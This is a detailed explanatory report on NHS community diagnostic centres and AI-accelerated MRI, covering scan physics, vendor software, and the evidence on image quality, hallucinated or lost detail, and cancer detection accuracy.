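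Centres need money for running costs to stay full, and Mackey told the Public Accounts Committee that a shortage of it was a large part of what limited diagnostics. "We could do more tests if we had more money," he said. His evidence suggests that at least some machines were not fully used in September 2025.

Extra scanning also requires radiographers. Sivey and Wen report that the number of NHS radiologists grew by 65% between 2010 and 2023, while the group of technical staff that includes radiographers grew by 38%. Between 2012/13 and 2023/24, the number of CT and MRI scans in the imaging dataset roughly doubled. A CDC that recruits radiographers from the local hospital leaves that hospital with fewer. Sivey and Wen could not tell whether the extra tests came from greater capacity or from existing staff and machines working more efficiently.

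#### Who the centres reach

The government wanted CDCs to reduce health inequalities. People in poorer areas are more likely to be diagnosed with late-stage cancer, and The King's Fund's *Are community diagnostic centres really moving care closer to home* (2022) notes that some groups put off seeking care until their symptoms are severe.

The locations are reasonably good on this measure. A study of the early sites, covered in Imperial College London's *New centres should bring diagnosis to the people*, found that they were generally close to more deprived areas. Sivey and Wen found that average household income was lower in neighbourhoods with a CDC than in England as a whole. They also estimated a larger effect in poorer areas, with 985 extra tests a month compared with 467 in better-off ones. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

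People may live near a centre and still not use it. Most of the early CDCs were on existing NHS sites, so the journey may not have changed much for many patients. Jonathan Clarke, one of the Imperial researchers, argued that places without any health services should get priority. Patients who attend seem to like the centres, and Mackey put satisfaction at about 93%, but satisfaction surveys don't include people who never attended.

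The centres were also unevenly spread between regions. NHS England reported that in March 2024 they did 11.8% of the main diagnostic tests in the South East but only 5.7% in the East of England. The East of England also had the largest share of patients waiting six weeks or more.

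## How AI shortens an MRI scan

An MRI scanner collects its data one line at a time, and most scans are slow because there are hundreds of lines to measure. AI acceleration software lets the scanner skip many of them. Scanners could always measure less data, but it is hard to get a usable picture that way because skipping lines makes the picture fold over itself and adds noise.

### How the scanner builds a picture

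A pulse of radio waves gives energy to hydrogen nuclei in the patient's body, and as they settle back they give off a faint radio signal. Coils around the patient pick up this signal, but each coil measures the combined signal from the whole region, so a single reading doesn't show where any part of it came from.

To work out where in the body signals come from, the scanner switches magnetic gradients on and off, which make its field slightly stronger on one side than the other. Each reading measures how strongly one *spatial frequency* is present in the image, as Phair, Botnar and Prieto explain in *Reconstruction techniques for accelerating dynamic cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* (2025). Low spatial frequencies are broad patterns that change slowly across the picture, such as the overall shape of an organ, while high ones make up fine texture and sharp edges.

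The readings fill a grid called k-space. Each point in the grid stands for a pattern across the whole picture rather than one place in the body. *k-Space tutorial* (Moratal, Vallés-Luch and colleagues, 2008) demonstrates this on a heart scan. Keeping only the middle of k-space gave a picture with the right light and dark areas but no clear outlines. Keeping only the outer part gave outlines and little else. Once the grid is full, a computer makes the picture using a Fourier transform, which adds up all the patterns at their measured strengths.

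The scanner can read a whole line of k-space from one echo of the signal because each position along one direction gives off a slightly different radio frequency, and a Fourier transform can separate the frequencies. Moving from one line to the next takes longer. The scanner marks positions in the other direction by shifting the phase of the signal (the timing of its peaks), and one echo is not enough to decode the shifts. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians* explains that the scanner has to repeat the measurement with a different shift each time. A picture with 320 rows of pixels therefore needs 320 lines. Taking fewer readings within a line saves almost no time, so a faster scan has to measure fewer lines or collect them more quickly.

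### What sets the scan time

A sequence is the programme of radio pulses and gradients that produces one type of picture, and an MRI appointment usually includes several. The most common in clinical practice, according to Larson Lab's *Fast Imaging Pulse Sequences*, is turbo spin echo, also called fast spin echo. After each starting pulse it collects a train of echoes, and each echo fills one line. The time it takes is:

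scan time = repetition time × lines × averages ÷ (echo train length × R)

The repetition time is the interval between one starting pulse and the next. The number of averages is how many times the scanner measures each line. Combining these repeated measurements reduces noise. R, the acceleration factor, is the amount of data a full acquisition would need divided by the amount the scanner measures.

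With a repetition time of 4 seconds, 320 lines, two averages and 16 echoes in each train, the full scan takes 4 × 320 × 2 ÷ 16 = 160 seconds. At R = 4, the scanner measures every fourth line and finishes in 40 seconds. The saving is often a little smaller, because many methods need every line in the middle of k-space. If the scanner measured all of the central 24 lines and every fourth line elsewhere, it would collect 98 lines instead of 80, and the scan would take 49 seconds.

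The other terms in the formula are harder to change. A longer echo train can blur the picture because the signal fades while the scanner is collecting it. The extra pulses also heat the patient's body slightly. Fewer averages mean more noise, and a shorter repetition time changes which tissues look bright.

Methods for measuring fewer lines existed long before AI. Moratal and colleagues describe leaving out the outermost lines, which makes the picture less sharp. Measuring 80% of the lines usually makes little visible difference, but measuring only 30% loses much of the fine detail. Because the two halves of k-space are nearly mirror images, the scanner can instead measure a little over half the lines and calculate the rest, though this adds noise. This method cannot quite halve the scan time, so cutting it to a quarter means skipping lines all over k-space.

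### What skipped lines cost

The spacing between lines determines how much of the body the picture covers. If the scanner measures only every second line, the picture covers half its former height, and tissue outside that half folds back over the rest. At R = 4, each point in the folded picture can be the sum of signals from four different places in the body. In a scan for suspected prostate cancer, tissue from elsewhere in the pelvis could appear over the prostate.

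The picture also gets noisier. For parallel imaging, the standard way to undo the folding, Phair and colleagues give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as:

SNR of the accelerated scan = SNR of the full scan ÷ (g × √R)

The √R is there because the scanner has fewer measurements to combine. The other factor, g, is the noise that the unfolding adds. It depends on how the coils are arranged and varies across the picture. With R = 4 and g = 1.3, the SNR is the full scan's divided by 2.6, or 38% of it.

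Repeating the measurements to recover the rest of the lost SNR would take too long. SNR rises only with the square root of the number of averages, so the scanner would need nearly seven times as many (2.6 × 2.6). The 40-second scan would then take about 270 seconds, far longer than the 160-second scan it was supposed to replace.

### Faster scans before AI

Parallel imaging uses the differences between coils, each of which picks up nearby tissue more strongly than distant tissue. Suppose that at R = 2, points A and B fold onto each other, and their true brightnesses are 10 and 5. Coil 1 picks up 90% of the signal from A and 20% from B, so it measures 9 + 1 = 10. Coil 2 picks up 30% from A and 80% from B, so it measures 3 + 4 = 7. The computer solves these two equations for the two unknown brightnesses and recovers 10 and 5.

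This works badly if the coils are too similar, because measurement errors then have a larger effect on the answer, which is the noise that g describes. If coil 1 picked up 60% from A and 50% from B, and coil 2 picked up 50% from A and 60% from B, an error of 0.1 in coil 1's measurement would shift the answer for A by about 0.55, compared with 0.12 for the original pair.

This example uses SENSE, which unfolds the picture after the Fourier transform. GRAPPA, the other common method, estimates each missing line in k-space as a weighted sum of neighbouring readings from all the coils. It works out the weights from the fully measured lines in the middle. With either method, R cannot exceed the number of coils, and noise usually limits it to less than that. SENSE needs a map of what each coil picks up, so the picture can contain errors if the patient moves after the mapping scan. Three-dimensional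 scans can skip lines in two directions, which ISMRM's *Acceleration Through Parallel Imaging & Compressed Sensing* says allows higher acceleration.

Researchers brought compressed sensing to MRI in the mid-2000s. It works because medical pictures, like photographs, can be compressed into far fewer numbers than they have pixels. The scanner skips lines in an irregular pattern, so the missing data show up as something like random noise instead of neat overlapping copies of the picture. The computer then searches for a picture that matches the measured lines and can be described with few numbers. In one type of heart scan, compressed sensing combined with parallel imaging at R = 8 gave image quality comparable to GRAPPA at R = 2.

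The search can be slow, and someone has to decide how strongly it should favour simple pictures. Noise remains if the preference is too weak, and the picture blurs if it is too strong. Phair and colleagues note that no single setting is best for every scan.

An MRI examination usually consists of a stack of slices. Simultaneous multi-slice imaging excites two or more of them at once, then uses the differences between coils to separate them. It doesn't have to skip any lines, so it avoids the √R loss, though the separation still adds noise.

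Multi-slice imaging disappointed some NHS hospitals. Jackson and Hutton's *Rapid implementation of MR AAT in NHS North West England* describes a programme that began in December 2021 and bought several kinds of acceleration software for 47 scanners. Jackson and Hutton found that multi-slice imaging worked best on joints and limbs, where a dedicated coil surrounds the body part, but four of the six sites that had it as their main method did not routinely scan joints or limbs. The method also exposes patients to more radio energy, and safety limits restricted its use on two hospitals' 3-tesla scanners (the tesla is the unit of magnet strength, and most hospital scanners are 1.5 or 3). In hindsight, they thought some of the purchases had been poor value.

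### Replacing the hand-made rule with a network

Compressed sensing can be written as a search for the picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

Here y is the measured data, and A is a model of the scanner. A weights a picture by each coil's sensitivity, performs a Fourier transform and keeps only the lines the scanner measured. Ax is therefore the data the scanner would have recorded if x were the true picture, and ‖Ax − y‖² measures how far this is from y.

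At high acceleration, many different pictures fit the measured lines about equally well. The term R(x), which is unrelated to the acceleration factor R, penalises implausible pictures, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In compressed sensing, a person designs the penalty, which could be, for example, the sum of the numbers needed to describe the picture in compressed form. AI reconstruction replaces the designed penalty with a neural network trained on real scans.

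A common design is the unrolled network, which works as follows:

1. The computer fills the skipped lines with zeros and applies a Fourier transform. This gives a folded, noisy picture.
2. The network turns that into a cleaner picture.
3. The computer calculates what data the cleaner picture would have produced, compares them with the measured data and corrects the picture where they differ. This is the data-consistency step.
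4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, one round is z = N(x) followed by x = z − ηAᴴ(Az − y). N is the network, Az − y is the mismatch, Aᴴ converts the mismatch back into a picture, and η sets the size of the correction. *Re-Visible Dual-Domain Self-Supervised Deep Unfolding Network for MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes the design as combining the physics of the scanner with what the network has learned about pictures. The design is also fast, because all the slow computation happens during training. One network that Phair and colleagues describe reconstructed 30 frames of a beating heart within 10 seconds, each from an eleventh of the full data.

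Matthias van Osch, an MRI physicist at Leiden University Medical Center who worked with Philips on its software, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that going back to the measured data was the answer to fears that AI would add things that aren't there. This is a strong safeguard because it rules out images that clearly contradict the measurements. But at R = 4 the scanner doesn't measure three quarters of the lines, and the coils supply only part of the missing information. The rest comes from the network's training, so the image can still be wrong in its details.

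#### How developers train the network

Developers usually start with fully measured scans. They delete most of the lines from each one, run the network on the rest and compare its output with the image from the full data. They then adjust the network's parameters to reduce the difference, and repeat this over many scans.

Full raw data used to be hard to get. New York University, working with Meta, released a large collection of it and in 2018 launched a public contest, the fastMRI challenge. The university says its own network made knee scans four times faster with excellent image quality. Philips developed SmartSpeed, which NHS hospitals now use, from one of the winning entries in the 2019 contest.

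After training, the developers fix the parameters, so a hospital scanner using the software doesn't keep learning from its patients. If it produces poor pictures of an unusual implant, for example, it will keep doing so until the maker updates the software. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, which tested Siemens software on routine brain and spine scans, the researchers could change only the acceleration factor and the number of averages in the AI package. Phair and colleagues list performance on scanners, magnet strengths and sequences outside the training data among the problems developers still have to solve.

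#### Training without full scans, and generative methods

For some scans, nobody can collect the full data. In heart scans the heart moves too much, and the signal fades too quickly in diffusion imaging, which measures how water moves through tissue and is part of the usual prostate examination. *Re-Visible Dual-Domain Self-Supervised Deep Unfolding Network for MRI Reconstruction* describes one of many recent attempts to train networks using only incomplete scans.

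SSDU, an earlier method of this kind, trains a network without giving it perfect pictures to copy. Its developers split the measured readings from each scan into two groups. The network reconstructs a picture from one group, and the developers check how well that picture predicts the other. The picture cannot predict the held-back readings well unless its anatomy is roughly right.

Some researchers do without a library of scans. *Self-supervised Deep Unrolled Model with Implicit Neural Representation Regularization for Accelerating MRI* (2025) trains only on the patient's own incomplete scan. It uses a small network that takes a position in the picture and returns the brightness there. The paper reports good results even at high acceleration, but notes that earlier methods trained on a single scan did worse than networks trained on full data. Methods that train afresh for each patient also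 tend to be slow, which is a drawback in a busy department. By contrast, *Cross-organ all-in-one parallel compressed sensing magnetic resonance imaging* (2025) uses one network for several organs.

Generative methods include diffusion models, the technology behind many AI image generators (and unrelated to diffusion imaging). Developers train them on good MRI pictures, without matching each one to an incomplete scan. To reconstruct a patient's scan, a diffusion model typically starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, while the computer repeatedly adjusts the result to fit the measured data more closely. Since the training doesn't depend on which lines the scanner will skip, one model can in principle work for many kinds of scan. Phair and colleagues found the results promising for still pictures but said researchers had done little work on moving ones.

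### Denoising and sharpening

A network can also save time by removing noise rather than filling in missing lines. The scanner runs a shorter, noisier scan, the computer reconstructs the picture in the ordinary way, and the network then removes the noise. Fransen, Roest and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 products in *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* and found that six used noise reduction, the most common approach.

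In the earlier example, the scanner cut the scan to 40 seconds by using R = 4 and keeping both averages, which left 38% of the SNR. It could also reach 40 seconds with R = 2 and a single average. The lower acceleration reduces g, perhaps to 1.1, so about 45% of the SNR remains. The network then has less noise to remove, and there is less folding to undo in the image.

If the scanner measures only the central 240 of 320 lines, the scan takes 120 seconds instead of 160, but the picture is softer. A sharpening network, trained on pairs of soft and sharp pictures, then estimates the fine detail lost with the outer lines.

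Denoising can also smooth away small signs of disease, a risk that four of the eight denoising studies in the review discussed. One group tried to prevent this by training its network with a focus on the noise it removed, so that it wouldn't remove diagnostic information too.

### The makers' products

The scanner makers sell their own software, and what it does varies a good deal, even within one brand. The table shows where each product acts and which of the 28 scanners that Jackson and Hutton list in the North West had it.

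| Product | Where the network acts | Main job | North West scanners with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Deep Resolve Boost | From raw data to picture | Forms a picture from less data and removes noise | 8 Sola |
| Siemens Deep Resolve Gain and Sharp | After basic reconstruction | Gain removes noise, Sharp adds resolution | 7 of the same 8 Sola |
| GE AIR Recon DL | Sources disagree | Removes noise and sharpens | 3 Signa Explorer, 1 MR450, 1 MR450W |
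| Philips SmartSpeed AI | Early in reconstruction, with repeated checks against the data | Forms a picture from less data and removes noise | 3 Ambition X, 3 Ingenia |
| Canon AiCE | After basic reconstruction | Removes noise | None |

Deep Resolve is a family of Siemens Healthineers products that includes Gain and Boost. According to the company's *Deep Resolve*, Gain estimates how noise varies across the image and removes more of it where it is worst, while Boost works from the raw data and can be combined with multi-slice imaging. It is unclear whether Gain counts as AI. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* lists it under deep learning, but IPEM's *MR Advanced Acceleration Technology*, a guide by UK medical physicists, describes Boost as AI-based denoising, "unlike" Gain.

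Philips built SmartSpeed on its compressed sensing product, Compressed SENSE, and said in 2022 that the combination could make scans three times as fast (Hall, *Philips Gets FDA Clearance for AI-Powered and MRI-Enhancing SmartSpeed Software*, 2022). It works better on three-dimensional scans, where it can skip lines in two directions.

The chest radiology paper classes AIR Recon DL as post-processing, which would mean it cleans up the picture after reconstruction. Fransen and colleagues group it with products that reconstruct images from raw data. Both may be partly right, since software can run during reconstruction and still rely on parallel imaging to fill in the missing lines. If it only removes noise, it cannot undo folding, so parallel imaging would still limit how many lines the scanner could skip. GE's newer product, Sonic DL, is aimed at higher acceleration. GE HealthCare's *Deep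 learning with SIGNA™ MRI scanners* claims acceleration of up to 12 times and scans up to 83% shorter. By the scan-time formula, measuring a twelfth of the data would shorten a scan by 92%, so either part of the scan doesn't shrink or the two figures come from different scans.

Canon has PIQE as well as AiCE. *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images* describes both as noise-reducing networks for MRI, designed for different tasks. Less information is available about Canon's products in the NHS, because the IPEM guide covers only Siemens, GE and Philips.

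#### How much shorter the scans get

The time saved depends heavily on the body part and on how slow the old scan was. At the end of 2025, McKee reported that knee scans on five scanners in Argentina fell from 8 minutes 27 seconds to 4 minutes 39 seconds (45%), while brain scans fell from 10 minutes 31 seconds to 8 minutes 5 seconds (23%). Shoulder and ankle scans became about 64% shorter. Fransen and colleagues reviewed studies of raw-data reconstruction, which reported savings from 19% to 96%. The 96% saving came from a heart scan cut from 176 seconds to 6.7 seconds, and no hospital should expect that across all its scans.

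Departments can use AI to improve image quality instead of saving time. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues (2026) compared 75 ordinary knee scans, set up to be quick, with 75 AI scans set up for image quality. A hospital that set up its AI scans for image quality might gain no extra appointments from the software.

### Which scanners can run the software

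The government's figure of 54% depends on which scanners count as "compatible", and that depends on the scanner's maker, model and software version. In the North West, seven older Siemens Aera and Skyra machines got multi-slice imaging because AI was not available for them. An eighth machine, at Bolton, was a Sola, the same model that ran Boost elsewhere, but it used version XA30 of the Siemens software, while all the Solas with Boost used XA51.

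Compatibility also changes over time. An early list in Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve in MRI* showed Boost as available only on the Vida and Lumina models, and support for the Sola came later.

GE and Philips claim that their AI works on a wider range of scanners. In May 2022, Imaging Technology News quoted the head of GE's MRI business as saying that AIR Recon DL was available on all its installed scanners, including models more than 20 years old. But some need more than a software update. Two of the five GE machines in the North West had a full hardware refresh, and those two account for about £1.07 million of the £2.74 million spent on AI for 18 scanners. The Philips team leader Nicola Pezzotti told AuntMinnie that SmartSpeed could run on any hardware, but one Philips scanner in the North West, on an older software version, received only Compressed SENSE. SmartSpeed Precise, a 2025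 product, works with all of the company's 1.5- and 3-tesla systems, according to Medical Device Network.

Hospitals with older machines can also buy software from independent companies. *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* tested SwiftMR, made by the South Korean company AIRS Medical. SwiftMR works on the standard image files that every scanner produces, so it runs with any make of scanner and any magnet strength. The community diagnostic centre in Fitzrovia, London, already uses it, according to RAD Magazine's *Software upgrade means speedier MRI scans at central London medical hub*. The drawback is that SwiftMR works from finished images, so it has no raw data to check its output against.

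The Department of Health and Social Care did not say which products it counts or how many NHS scanners are compatible. If all 656 MRI scanners in the March 2025 count were compatible, 54% would be about 350 machines. The true number is probably lower, because some older Siemens scanners can't run Siemens's AI. Replacing those scanners would increase the number of compatible machines, so the percentage could fall even as more hospitals installed the software.

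## Image quality and errors in AI-accelerated MRI

In November the Department of Health and Social Care said that AI acceleration software lets services do more scans "while maintaining image quality", but it cited no study. The evidence mostly supports the claim if it refers to how the images look, because radiologists usually rate AI-accelerated images as highly as standard ones, or higher. Far fewer studies have checked whether radiologists find the same tumours in both, and the best of those include only a few dozen cancers.

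### How a network can lose or invent detail

Where the scanner has skipped lines, the network relies partly on what it learned from other people's scans. It may smooth away a small, faint tumour, because the tumour may add no more to the measured signal than noise does, and healthy tissue is far more common in the training scans. If noise or leftover folding looks a little like a blood vessel, the network may also turn it into a convincing one.

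The data-consistency step can't correct an error that fits every line the scanner measured. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) demonstrates this by adding details to brain scans with a method designed to leave almost no trace in the measured data. A U-Net, a common type of image network, treated the trace as noise and produced nearly the same picture with the detail as without it. This proves that a network can lose a detail, but not that it often does. Most real tumours should be easier to recover, because a small bright spot contributes a little to every line of k-space, including the ones the scanner measures.

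Researchers call these errors hallucinations. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a hallucination as an error plausible enough to fool the person using the image. Ordinary MRI faults, such as folding or streaks, are usually easy to recognise. In one of the paper's examples, an AI program sharpened a low-resolution CT image and added two loops of bowel that the patient did not have. The mistake became obvious only next to the full-resolution image.

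They argue that AI could be worse for patients even if it makes fewer serious errors than older methods, because doctors are less likely to notice the errors it does make. According to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025), older methods can visibly smooth out fine structures, but staff can turn down the setting that causes this and accept more artefacts in return. Radiologists have no reason to make such a change if they cannot tell that something is missing, as may happen with AI.

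### Why average scores miss these errors

Developers usually judge a network by how closely its pictures match those from full scans. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared error over the whole picture, and a higher figure means a closer match. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and averages the results. A score of 1 means the two pictures are identical.

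A small tumour barely affects an average over millions of points. Suppose the tumour fills a fraction f of the scanned volume, and losing it makes the squared error there r times as large as elsewhere. The PSNR then falls by:

10 × log₁₀(1 + f × (r − 1)) decibels

Erasing a spot of 100 cubic millimetres, about 6 mm across, from an image of a brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres lowers the PSNR by only 0.03 decibels, even if the mean squared error in the spot is 100 times that in the rest of the brain. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure for a small stroke in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*. Squaring also removes the sign of the error, so a network's penalty for missing a bright spot is the same as for adding a false one of the same size and brightness.

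Developers could make up for this by asking radiologists to assess the same images, but few do. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 brain studies and found only 18 that recorded both a similarity score and a reader's assessment on the same data. None calculated how closely the scores tracked radiologists' diagnostic judgements. The share of studies with any reader assessment fell from 32% up to 2019 to 18% in 2020–2022, and was 21% after that. Mai and colleagues describe their counts as minimums because they depend on what each study reported.

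The scores are still useful for telling good methods from bad ones, but they are poor evidence that a method is safe for small lesions.

### Early warnings

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019; journal version 2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They compared the networks with compressed sensing methods to make sure that any failure came from the network rather than the difficulty of the problem.

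In the first test, a computer searched for a tiny change to the original image that would damage the reconstruction most. Some changes too small to see produced false structures that a doctor could have mistaken for anatomy. The second test added small but visible details, including playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT". One CT network lost them completely and one MRI network badly blurred them, but another MRI network reproduced them well even though its training had included nothing similar. In the third test, the researchers gave the networks more data per scan than they had been trained on. Three produced worse images, which is a concern if hospital staff can change the acceleration factor on a scanner.

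The first test looks for the worst case, and a real scan is unlikely to contain the exact pattern of noise that causes it. Antun and colleagues accepted that large studies might show that such failures are rare. Their results also varied widely between networks, so a good result for one product is weak evidence about another.

False features appeared in the second fastMRI challenge, held in 2020, without anyone searching for a worst case. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers removed lines from full brain scans and asked teams to reconstruct the images. Six radiologists compared the best entries with the full scans in 18 cases, judging how well the images showed disease.

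At fourfold acceleration the results were mostly good, and in some cases the radiologists could hardly tell the top three entries apart. But one network added a false vessel, possibly because of surgical staples in the patient's head. At eightfold acceleration, another network added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft and blurred the edge of a tumour. Some networks made an abnormality look like a normal fold or vessel, which may be the most dangerous error for a cancer patient. These images had high SSIM scores, although the entry with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best rating in 16 of the 18 cases.

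Several radiologists said none of the images made at eightfold acceleration would be acceptable in practice. Muckley and colleagues put the limit for ordinary two-dimensional scans between fourfold and eightfold acceleration.

#### Later tests

Networks have improved since 2020, but researchers still find these errors. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) tested an automatic method for finding false structures. In one test, a U-Net removed a fold of the brain from an image at only threefold acceleration. The detection method missed some errors, both in the U-Net's images and in images reconstructed without AI, so hospitals could not rely on it to catch everything.

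Later work also tested networks that repeatedly compare their image with the measured data, as unrolled networks do. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input could make these networks produce false structures. The paper concludes that noise alone could easily do the same in practice. This conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed, because random noise is much less likely to contain a damaging pattern than a deliberate search is to find one.

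It remains unclear how often installed software causes important errors by removing real features from an image or adding false ones. Mai and colleagues say their review cannot answer this. A good answer would require thousands of patients to have both a standard and an accelerated scan, which would use up the scanner time the software is meant to save.

### How the images look to radiologists

In most clinical studies, radiologists rate the images for sharpness, noise and overall quality. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, for example, four neuroradiologists compared 113 pairs of standard and AI-accelerated images from 26 patients without knowing which was which. In *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, 49 people had both standard and AI-accelerated shoulder scans, and two radiologists rated the images blind.

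*Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* tested AI-accelerated MRI after brain tumour surgery, when doctors use scans to check whether any tumour remains. AI cut the scan time by 42% on 1.5-tesla scanners and about 30% on 3-tesla ones. Radiologists, surgeons and cancer specialists preferred the AI images. On the 1.5-tesla scanners, the AI version occasionally changed a reader's view of whether any tumour was left. The AI image may have been clearer in those cases, or it may have been misleading, and the readers' preference for AI images doesn't show which.

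The largest body of evidence is on the prostate. Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 33 studies in *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*. AI shortened T2-weighted scans, which show the prostate's anatomy, to between 13% and 64% of their former length. In a pooled analysis of eight studies, the AI images had slightly better quality ratings, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The pattern of results suggested that studies unfavourable to AI may have gone unpublished. The studies were also small, with a median of 46 participants for T2-weighted imaging.

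Some breast studies use AI to improve images rather than to shorten scans. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* covers 49 women and compares AI and conventional images made from the same raw data. Neither image came from a shorter scan, so the study can't show whether a faster breast MRI would be as good.

Many of these studies involve the companies that make the software. Two employees of AIRS Medical helped write the shoulder study. An employee of Subtle Medical co-wrote *Comparison of Deep-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Knee MRI with Conventional Sequences* (Husain, Belmustakov and colleagues, 2026), which tested the company's product. Siemens staff co-wrote *Feasibility of deep learning-accelerated ultrafast T1-weighted VIBE Dixon imaging of the pelvis* (Nedelcu, Russe and colleagues, 2026), which assesses image quality and readers'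 confidence when looking for cancer spread. Independent studies that check the diagnosis would be more convincing, although company involvement doesn't make the results wrong and researchers often need a maker's help to get at raw data.

### Whether radiologists find the same disease

#### Prostate

van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, ran one of the strongest tests so far. Eight experienced radiologists read scans from 120 men, 25 of whom had significant cancer confirmed by biopsy. The researchers threw away part of the data from each T2-weighted scan to imitate scans three and six times as fast as the hospital's usual one, then reconstructed them with a research network. Each radiologist gave a suspicion score for the T2-weighted images alone, and another after seeing the diffusion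 images, which the researchers left at full length.

The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a man with significant cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a man without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| | Usual scan | Three times as fast | Six times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2-weighted scan time (minutes:seconds) | 3:18–8:40 | 1:06–2:53 | 0:33–1:27 |
| AUROC, T2-weighted images alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
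| AUROC, with full-length diffusion images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity, T2-weighted images alone | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Overall image quality, out of 4 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

The radiologists rated the fastest images slightly higher than the usual ones, but their accuracy on T2-weighted images alone fell from 0.86 to 0.80. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but van Lohuizen and colleagues included only 25 men with significant cancer, too few to rule out a real loss. Their direct comparison of the usual and fastest scans showed a smaller fall of 0.04, with a range from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. Radiologists also agreed with each other less on the fastest T2-weighted images.

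With the diffusion images added, accuracy hardly changed and sensitivity stayed at 97%. This suggests that, as a precaution, hospitals could accelerate some sequences heavily and keep another closer to its usual length. The scanner measures each sequence separately, so a tumour missing from one image may still appear in another.

Pausch, Filleböck and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-fast biparametric MRI in prostate cancer assessment*, used actual fast scans made with Siemens Deep Resolve, a product family the NHS also uses. Each of 123 men had both a standard examination of 20 minutes 33 seconds and a fast one of 3 minutes 28 seconds. Two radiologists each detected 94% of the 35 significant cancers with either examination, missing two each time.

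Much of the 17 minutes saved by the fast examination came from leaving out the injected dye and two of the three T2-weighted views, not from AI. The remaining T2-weighted view was 40% shorter and the diffusion scan was about 70% shorter.

Only 62 of the men had a biopsy, and doctors chose them based on the standard scan. The study could have detected a cancer that only the standard scan showed, but one that neither scan showed would usually have counted as a correct all-clear. The margin of error is also wide. With only 35 cancers, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 81% to 99%.

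A trial with separate groups would need about 700 men with significant cancer in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 94% to 90%. It would need fewer if every man had both scans, but still many more than 25 or 35. Ursprung and colleagues could not estimate the effect on diagnosis by combining earlier studies, because only one of their 33 gave enough detail to calculate it. Thirteen of the studies compared radiologists' suspicion scores, which help decide who has a biopsy, on AI and conventional images. Most found good agreement or no significant difference, but in one the score changed in 6% of patients.

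#### Brain, breast and joints

AI can make small brain tumours easier to see. *Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis* reports that readers found 86% of 281 metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere) on AI-enhanced images and 79% on standard ones. For metastases under 5 mm, the figures were 78% and 69%. This suggests that AI doesn't always smooth small lesions away, although the software was improving the images, not making up for a shorter scan. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) also examined detection, in 47 patients, but compared two kinds of AI with each other.

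Mai and colleagues compared a two-minute AI-assisted brain scan with a ten-minute one in 66 emergency and hospital patients. Two neuroradiologists reached the same main diagnosis in 65 of them. In the other patient, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan used slices 5 mm thick instead of 4 mm, so the AI may not have been the cause. Overall quality ratings did not differ between the two scans, despite the less visible spot.

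The evidence for breast MRI is at an earlier stage. *Advancing breast cancer diagnosis* found that AI-reconstructed diffusion images worked well for telling cancers from harmless lumps, but describes the work as a proof of concept. It recommends larger studies and a direct comparison with MRI that uses injected dye.

*Highly accelerated knee magnetic resonance imaging using deep neural network (DNN)–based reconstruction* found comparable detection of ligament, meniscus and cartilage damage on scanners from several manufacturers. Readers graded cartilage damage too high or too low in two of 45 image sets. Some of the ligament results are based on five or fewer injuries, which is too few to learn much about uncommon errors. Good knee results are also weak evidence about cancer detection, because finding a torn ligament is very different from finding a faint 5 mm tumour.

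### Patients and scanners unlike the training data

A network's results are less predictable for scans unlike those it was trained on. The fastMRI organisers tested networks trained only on Siemens scans with scans from GE and Philips machines. Most worked fairly well on Philips data, but many did poorly on GE data. The GE files lacked some extra readings that the other two makers store, and this small difference made many networks unusable without changes. Scanner makers can avoid the problem by training networks on scans from their own machines, but a product meant to work with any make needs testing on each one.

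Metal implants distort the magnetic field around them, and a network may turn that distortion into a false structure, such as the vessel near the surgical staples. Testing how a network handles rare diseases is harder. Granstedt and colleagues point out that even a large training set may lack rare abnormalities, and hospitals may see too few cases to notice a pattern of errors.

Children differ from adults in tissue contrast as well as size. For example, the contrast between the brain's grey and white matter changes a good deal in the first two years of life, so a network trained on adults might not reproduce it correctly. Children also have a lot to gain from shorter scans, which may spare some of them a sedative or general anaesthetic.

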